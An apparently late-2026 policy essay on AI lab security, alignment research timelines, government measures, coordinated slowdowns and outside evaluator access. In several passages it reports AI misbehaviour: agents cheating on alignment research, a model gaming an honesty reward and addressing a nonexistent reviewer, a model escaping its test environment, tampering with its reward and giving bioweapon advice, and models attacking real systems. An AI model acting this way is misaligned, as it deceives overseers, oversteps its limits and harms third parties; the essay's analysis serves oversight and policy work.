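The most encouraging result so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026). AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. According to the headline of Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), Claude tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. That rate is low, but someone has to catch the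 cheating before further work builds on a false result.

The failures had to be measurable because the agents needed a score to judge whether an idea had worked. In the same month, *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can recognise good research before anyone has done it. For each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, models picked the one they judged better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

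Even the 60% score may overstate the model's ability. It amounts to about 55 of 92 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Testing several models raises the chance that one of them scores that high by luck. Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Newer models are much better at mathematics and programming, so this is some evidence that research judgment doesn't automatically improve with those skills. But the test has only 92 pairs, and experts' preferences are an imperfect guide to which research will succeed.

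The two results are compatible because AI can already search for a remedy once people have found a fault and built a test for it, but people still have to decide which faults matter. Anthropic's incidents show how much depends on finding the fault and building the test. Its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it had never run an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Automated researchers might have reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning quickly if someone had given them a test for it, but Anthropic wrote the relevant tests only after the incidents.

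Handing alignment research to AI systems also makes the results harder to trust. Anthropic's February policy anticipates that AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk judgments, and warns that a capable model could manipulate the evidence. A lab would then need a way to check the work without relying on the model's honesty. Automated research can save time on the well-defined parts of alignment, but there is little evidence yet that it can replace an early start on the rest.

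### What happened to the promise to pause?

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy offered a different way to give alignment research more time. GovAI explains that the company had promised to pause developing and deploying a model if it could not put adequate protections in place before the model reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. It gave three main reasons:

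- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for persuading other labs and governments to act.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth.
- The protections for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build alone. RAND's doubts about SL5 were its example.

The policy adds that if one lab paused while others went ahead, the least careful labs would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

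This argument is serious, because a pause by one lab might achieve little, and a lab that falls behind loses access to the newest models, which safety researchers may need. But the pledge mattered because it would bind the company when it had strong reasons not to stop. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before it ever had to pause. It rejected the option of defining easier protections and keeping the pledge in name, because that would have undermined the policy's purpose. Dropping the pledge was more honest, but it left no fixed point at which the company must stop.

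Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals, regular risk reports and a commitment to try to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If every lab waits for that confidence, none will act first, so the company now wants outside rules and coordinated pacing.

Many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reported that some no longer trusted labs' safety commitments at all, and asked why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic could not. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise industry standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that its example has much more influence if its models are at the frontier. He pointed to costly choices such as delaying Mythos and backing state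 safety laws.

Those choices are evidence that Anthropic will give up some money and speed for safety, but not that it would give up its place at the frontier. Amodei's theory gives it a continuing reason to stay there.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's announcement cited the abandoned pause commitments. The signatories include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 of them by 24 November (*AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

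The statement shows how widely Anthropic's claim to be the careful lab has lost support, but it contains no new evidence about the company's models. It is also unfair to say Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, at least in February, when it published its reasons at length. The main charge is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic does warn about self-improving AI while trying to stay at the frontier. Its defence is that the world is safer with a careful lab there. The signatories reject that defence, and these facts are consistent with either view.

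The policy change began to matter in November, when Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated progress had been met. For AI at about that level, the February policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's best guess about the July models falls short of such an argument. A gap like this might have forced a pause under the old policy, although Anthropic had never defined the protections for the higher levels. The new policy lets the company continue but requires it to describe the gap in a risk report.

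### Ahead of need or after failure?

Anthropic did some of its alignment work before the summer's incidents. In February it undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also been earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating environments faster than its systems could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before using them again.

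An experiment suggests that this effort was worthwhile. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that had encouraged cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the public Claude models tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. Because the experiment concentrated the bad environments in training, it doesn't show what would have happened without the April freeze, but it makes a worse outcome that summer plausible.

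Even this work was partly reactive, since Anthropic acted after it saw the model cheating and its own checks falling behind. The failures in outside tests got less attention. Anthropic searched for such incidents in July only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January break-in, in which a Claude model attacked real systems. Staff found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting material for METR.

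On this record, the labs have mostly repaired failures after they happened, although Anthropic's work in the spring probably prevented some. Much of the repair was quick. Anthropic built its blocking system within about a month, and a tester can check whether a machine is connected to the internet in far less time. Preventing the simplest containment failures didn't require years of research, so the labs had little excuse for not doing it before 2026.

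The faults in the models themselves will take longer to fix. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, although extra alignment training seems to reduce it. When Anthropic recreated the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on real systems. Anthropic says that designing tests to reveal this is an open research problem, and it can't say when anyone will solve it.

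## Can governments be ready in time?

Labs cannot do some of the slow work themselves, such as thorough staff vetting, but governments also need time to prepare. They need staff who can test a frontier model and interpret the results, and the legal power to hold back a dangerous model or demand better security. They need to share intelligence about likely attackers with labs, which requires security clearances for some lab employees. They also need a secure place to keep any model that turns out to be too important for an ordinary data centre.

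The United States had little of this in early 2025. Gladstone AI warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the Chinese government might know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did, because China spies on American companies and US agencies do not. Insiders also told Gladstone that nation states regularly stole leading models' weights, though nobody has publicly confirmed this. In January 2025 the White House revoked a 2023 order that made companies share safety test results with the government. The order was the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

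### A project run by the government

Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that officials would recognise the stakes and that the leading labs would join an effort run with the state, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. The companies could work for the government much as defence contractors do, so it would not have to nationalise them. This design is attractive because it would bring vetting, guards and intelligence to the labs all at once.

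Gladstone's team thinks such a project would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and spies who disrupt rival projects as well as protect this one. Parts are a serious problem because Chinese factories make key components for American data centres and Taiwan makes most of the AI chips. Moving that production to the United States would take years, but a project built from today's parts might contain hidden Chinese devices. In April 2025, Gladstone thought the country might have to break ground on a fully secure, gigawatt-scale site within months. Twenty months later, the publicly known work on such sites is still at the prototype stage.

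Shielding and guards would add to the cost of a cluster that Aschenbrenner priced at $100 billion or more. The president might be able to direct chips to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets him compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute how far this power goes without Congress or the courts.

The main objection is that a badly run project might damage national security more than leaving AI with private labs would. Hastings-Woodhouse shares this concern but takes no position on whether the government should start a project. She proposes seven safeguards, based on interviews with specialists, including a board of technical experts with legal authority to refuse a new training run and an emergency stop that engineers as well as leaders can trigger. Such safeguards also partly address the fear that a single project would concentrate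 too much power. But Congress would have to pass a law to give the board its authority, so a project with good oversight would take longer to set up, and in a crisis the government would be tempted to skip the oversight.

### Tools held in reserve

Nevo wants the government to develop strong protection now and decide later who must use it, an aim he calls "optionality". He proposes a two-to-three-year programme led from the White House.

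Much of the work would go to agencies that already have the skills. The National Security Agency would teach labs how it audits software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite unsafe code and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. The government would also share some of its technology for detecting hardware tampering, which it has often kept to itself. For staff vetting, labs may need exceptions to employment law, and Nevo points to the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Every three months, government hackers and spies would attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, break-ins and real employees' logins, imitating a hostile state more closely than a commercial testing firm could.

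After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would build small, secure pilot sites that could run models but not train them. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilots are the most useful part of this plan in the short term. If a lab discovered after training that a model was dangerous or strategically important, it could move the model to a pilot. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the pilot could be much smaller than the lab's own data centre. Anthropic's plans for isolation also start with the machines that run its models.

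The plan's weakness is that nobody would have to use the tools. Nevo leaves open whether the government should eventually require labs to use them, reward labs that do, or leave the choice to them. A lab in a close race could refuse all the tools until a crisis. A refuge for finished models also would not protect algorithmic insights.

### Rules for private labs

A third approach leaves AI development with the companies but imposes legal duties on them. In September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders. The groups asked for binding standards set by government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws (ARI, 2026). Their main worry was models escaping control, but the same measures could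 cover theft.

Anthropic (2026) made a more detailed proposal in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to:

- maintain a security programme against outsiders and insiders, "scaled to the consequences of compromise"
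- test their defences regularly, including those around weights and algorithmic secrets, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found
- report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it
- engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment

The framework doesn't specify which attackers the programme must stop, even though Anthropic's own safety policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. A company could meet the "scaled to the consequences" standard at SL3 by arguing that its current model is only moderately valuable. The framework also leaves open how much power an agency should have to block models. In one version, the agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to go to court.

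Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, was harsher about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. He called it much weaker than the leading House bill and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release even harder to stop. These criticisms support ARI's case for letting the government set the standards.

Regulation costs taxpayers little, since companies pay for most of the security and the state pays for an agency to check it. It can also start quickly if it requires only what labs can already do. But a law can't create tamper-resistant chips, shielded buildings or security clearances, so no lab could comply if Congress required SL5 tomorrow. Nevo's programme would therefore help most alongside regulation, with the government developing the tools and a regulator deciding when labs must use them.

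### What did governments have in December 2026?

The main federal measure is an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order explicitly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), thought the voluntary scheme could still become a foundation for stronger oversight.

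The White House finished the framework on time in early August but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Some secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability, but this secrecy means outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers the security of model weights at all.

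The government has people who can test models. In May, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. But the agreements cover testing what models can do, which takes different skills from testing whether a spy could steal them.

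The federal government also turned out to have more power than the order suggested. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these events and treats the result as licensing in practice. The episode shows that the government can stop a release within days. But withdrawing a model from customers does little for security, because the weights stay on the same servers, where someone can still try to steal them.

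On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only a start. A White House group called the SI Force now wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

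State laws are binding but leave most choices to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework that includes how they protect the weights of unreleased models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's framework would close this gap. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state does (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

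The European Union comes closest to imposing a direct duty. Its AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a company must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and its own insiders. That is roughly the aim of SL3. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is reasonable because attackers could download the better model instead of stealing the weaker one.

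Technical standards are at an earlier stage. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidelines many organisations follow, published a draft titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for new weaknesses. The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, staff, suppliers and the systems that control power and cooling to a related project, although securing these accounts for much of the work needed for SL5.

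The draft is voluntary for companies. But in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley points out that earlier NIST guidelines became conditions of federal contracts, and the same could happen here. Labs that sell to the government would then have to comply, even without a new law. That is still some way off, since the administration called for these standards in July 2025 and a year later NIST had only a first draft of one part.

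| Measure | Must labs protect weights? | To what standard? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No public duty | Unknown, as the framework is secret | Federal testers, if the company takes part |
| White House accord | No legal duty | None in law | Outside evaluators and board members |
| California SB 53 | They must describe how they protect unreleased models | The company's own | The state, which can seek fines |
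| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | The company's own | The state, from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | The company's own | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| NIST draft | No | Not yet set | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | "Adequate", against attackers the company names | The EU's AI Office |

None of these measures publicly requires SL4, so a lab could obey every law in the table and still be an easy target for a capable intelligence service.

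### Which comes first?

Three serious bills in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with some Republican support, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

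Those 18 months haven't started yet. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). That may help stricter bills pass Congress, but the president might not sign them. If the SAFE AI Act became law at the end of March 2027, most of it would take effect at the end of September 2028.

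| Date | Public measures | Forecasts and company targets |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws begin | |
| Early 2027 | | Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate or greatly accelerate top research teams |
| During 2027 | | Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers |
| March 2028 | | OpenAI aims for a true automated AI researcher |
| During 2028 | Illinois audits begin | |
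| September 2028 | Most of the SAFE AI Act would begin, if it passed in March 2027 | |
| End of 2028 to end of 2029 | Nevo's programme would finish, if it began now | |

If the forecasts are right, automated research will arrive with only today's rules in force. Labs will have published frameworks and reported some incidents, and federal officials will have tested some of the labs' models. But Illinois law will not yet have required independent auditors to check labs' security, and the government will not have finished a secure site for an important model. If automated research arrives in 2030 instead, all the measures in the table could be working by then, provided Congress and the White House act in 2027.

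Governments can move faster in an emergency, as the export controls showed, but they are quickest at stopping things. An emergency order can't produce trained evaluators or a shielded building, so work on those should start early.

### Slowing the whole field

Governments could also try to lengthen *T*, the time until AGI arrives, instead of shortening *L*, the time it takes to build protection. Under coordinated pacing, all the leading labs would slow down together and outsiders would verify that they had. It is meant to solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because no lab would fall behind by keeping to the agreement.

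In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive supported a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believed researchers could now use the extra time well because current models show many of the relevant faults. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked other systems. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents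 might take over the entire internet. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The heads of several rival companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, backed the idea within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and then "Washington called it a hoax", as Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

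*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for a law. Amodei still rejects a full pause, but he wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will voluntarily try 14 days. The company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to strengthen the security of its weights.

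Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each model generation absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which is at least within the range Amodei hopes for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because a lab could keep using its previous model for research while it waited.

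Enforcing a limit would be difficult. Somebody has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a lab could avoid the threshold by improving its models in many small steps. Evaluators inside the company might notice this, but they would be new insiders with access to secrets, so they would need vetting. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support. Anthropic has promised a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December and, by 15 January, either a framework for controlling the pace of AI or an explanation of why it won't publish one (Anthropic).

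China is a harder problem because outsiders can't easily see what a Chinese lab is training, and the incident-reporting hotline that the White House has agreed with China doesn't limit what either country builds. Amodei would keep tight controls on chip exports so that American labs could slow down without falling behind. Parekh reports his estimate that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and nearly half of the three-month gap that Raschka calculated for open-weight models. A slowdown also makes theft more rewarding, since a rival that stole a model during the delay could use it immediately.

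Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives more than the idea. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's wish to keep state laws and the companies' legal liability, but objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself. The six-week delay partly answers this objection, because it has a real cost and Anthropic chose it without waiting for a law. But Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, so the company can drop them.

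Even the longer legal waits, of 12 to 18 months, would not give labs enough time to reach the strongest security, because the gap between the 2027 forecasts and the faster schedule for SL5 is more than two years. Another of Amodei's principles could give them enough time, because the government would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match, however long that took. Regulators would need to judge how capable a model was and how well a lab protected it, and they would need the legal power to block it. A government that wants to slow AI down therefore needs much the same experts and laws as one that wants to keep up with it.

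## Could the urgency itself do harm?

Some people share Aschenbrenner's forecast and still think his essays did harm. They fear that by describing AGI as the prize in a contest with China, he helped start the contest.

### A threat to one country or to everyone?

Political scientists call it "securitisation" when someone with authority persuades others that a problem threatens the survival of something they value. People then accept measures they would normally refuse, such as detention without trial. The number of deaths doesn't determine which problems people treat this way. A missile that killed five people might well start a war, but nobody expects a country to bomb its neighbour's power station because smoke from it drifts over the border and kills ten people a year.

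Nathan Sears used this idea in his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, to explain why powerful states often fail to deal with dangers to all of humanity. He looked at ten cases, including nuclear weapons, global warming and AI. In each, people could present the danger as a threat to humanity, which called for joint restraint, or as a threat to one nation, which called for getting ahead of rivals. Sears found that joint action failed where the national framing prevailed. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. States did better on the ozone hole and biological weapons.

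In the summer of 2024, a critic applied this theory to *Situational Awareness*, counting 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Aschenbrenner worried most about China stealing an automated researcher. The critic thought he should have worried more about the explosive growth in AI's abilities that such a researcher would make possible.

On this view, Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to predict. AGI might cost so much that governments would pay for it only if they thought national survival depended on it, so persuading them of this would bring AGI closer. They would then find it hard to slow down, even with a comfortable lead. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War Americans armed against a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. A rival that expected AGI to defeat its nuclear deterrent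 might attack first.

The claim about money has been wrong so far, since private investors and companies such as Alphabet have paid for most of the race. The claim that governments find it hard to slow down has more support. When Amodei proposed that the leading labs slow down together, Washington called the idea a hoax.

Readers of the critique objected that its claim that such failures are dangerous is true by definition, because Sears counts a case as a failure only if states fail to reduce the danger. The critic conceded that the point was badly worded, and relied instead on the historical claim that the national framing causes states to fail. Ten cases can't establish that, because the technologies were so different. Atomic bombs, for example, can win wars, unlike the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. States may have treated the bomb as a national matter because it was so useful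 to armies, and AI resembles the bomb in this respect.

Another reader asked what else could work, suggesting that national security officials might be the only people able to make a sceptical administration take AI risk seriously if American politics made both a pause and a common effort to protect humanity unlikely. The critic answered that poor prospects for one approach are no reason to back another with a worse record. Events since then have not settled the argument. The administration now tests frontier models and has agreed an incident hotline with China. The national framing therefore hasn't ruled out all cooperation, though a hotline is much less than mutual restraint.

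### Does a lead make the leader careful?

Aschenbrenner's own defence is that with a lead of a year or two, the United States could spend an extra six months on alignment in the middle of the most dangerous period. This works only if security widens the lead, the leader uses some of it for safety work, and rivals do not speed up enough to cancel it.

Suppose an American lab needs 24 months to reach AGI and a Chinese rival needs 36 on its own, or 27 if it can steal what it lacks. Security that prevents the theft widens the American lab's lead from three months to twelve. But if the rival becomes alarmed and works 25% faster, it finishes in about 29 months, and the lead is less than five. If it works a third faster, it finishes in 27 months, and the lead is three months, the same as it would have been without the security.

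Whether a rival becomes alarmed probably depends more on what it thinks the front-runner intends than on how strong the front-runner's security is. Beijing would learn far more about those intentions from a president announcing a national project to win superintelligence than from a company protecting its servers against criminals. But very strong security can also cause alarm, because a government that cannot see what a rival is doing may assume the worst, as Americans did about Soviet missiles.

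The leader may not use its lead for safety either. American labs compete mainly with one another, and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are about equally capable. A year's lead over China gives Anthropic no time to spare if OpenAI is a week behind. A national lead therefore gives the American labs time for safety only if they agree to slow down together. Aschenbrenner's argument leaves out this step, which Amodei's plan for coordinated pacing includes. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is a small example of a lab using its lead for safety on its own.

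### Should data centres stay vulnerable?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes the opposite, that no lead would last. Rivals would sabotage the leader's project, because a state with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm all the others. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and proposes that states turn it into a stable form of deterrence. States would warn one another which projects they consider intolerable, respond to those projects in steps, starting with limited sabotage, and open their own projects to inspection.

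Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, the supply chains for AI chips are fragile, and the labs' security is "remarkably lax". The weak security that Aschenbrenner wants to fix is therefore part of what they think holds the race in check. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortifying data centres to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. A country that felt safe from retaliation would have been freer to attack, so each side was safer if both stayed exposed.

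Yet they also want labs to protect their weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. A lab can, up to a point, protect its weights and still be open to sabotage, because a thief has to get data out, while a saboteur has to get something in. A hardware limit on outgoing data would make stealing the weights very slow but leave the power lines and cooling plant as exposed as before. Full isolation is harder to reconcile with deterrence because it would close off the quietest ways to spy on a project or corrupt it, and a frightened rival might turn to bombs instead. Isolation would also make inspections more important, since they would have to provide much of the information that spies now gather.

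Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that such deterrence would work. They argue that a state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would still be useful, because they would force the state to spend money on defences, which would reveal its intentions. This is a considerably weaker claim, since a determined state might still get its superintelligence.

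David Abecassis objects that automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years more likely, but a rival would still have to notice the research. They would treat fully autonomous AI research as one line that no state may cross, but even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how fast the company's research was moving. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, and its government might strike too early or too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their plan. They are right, but poor visibility is also a reason not to rely on threats until states have agreed on inspections.

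### What secrecy costs

Outsiders need some access to a lab to check whether its models are safe, and that access can conflict with security. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its models' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on the same investigation.

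OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

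The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in online posts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its rules for such an investigation when he took part in it. Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed.

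Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting and which the IT department failed to remove when she later asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot check these accounts, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the letter consists of the researchers' own statements. Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing what the job requires, especially when the rules are new. OpenAI also had good reason to be strict, because insiders are one of the biggest threats to a lab's secrets. A month earlier, The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. The three researchers deny leaking it.

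That article shows why it is hard to decide what labs should keep secret. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to guard unpublished techniques like this one. But the article raised the concern that the technique made the model harder to monitor, and if it did, outside safety researchers had a strong reason to know about it.

Whatever the truth about the dismissals, staff who don't know the reasons for them can't tell what they may safely say to an outside evaluator. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clear rules, which would help both security and safety. Aschenbrenner's dismissal involved a similar dispute, since he says he removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it with outside researchers. He now recommends state-backed security that would threaten leakers with prison, and under that system such a dispute could end in a criminal trial.

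Too much fear of speaking can also weaken security. Anthropic learned that contractors were misusing its models only because an outsider told it.

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose well before the usual tests of a finished model, so those tests could not have caught it.

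The access falls short of Altman's promise. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to a safety researcher interviewed in Huo Jingnan's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026). Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

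Even so, the terms show how a lab can protect confidential information without controlling evaluators' conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. The company may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluators may explain how the removals affect their conclusions. They need OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything they learn from an employee and cannot establish independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can make the refusal public.

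Evaluators add some risk of a leak. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking, as in Nevo's illustration, adding six people to a group of 20 raises the chance of at least one leaker from 33% to 41%. That is a good reason not to let evaluators copy the weights. They can do much of their work by questioning a model and reading its training records on the lab's machines.

### Who controls the controllers?

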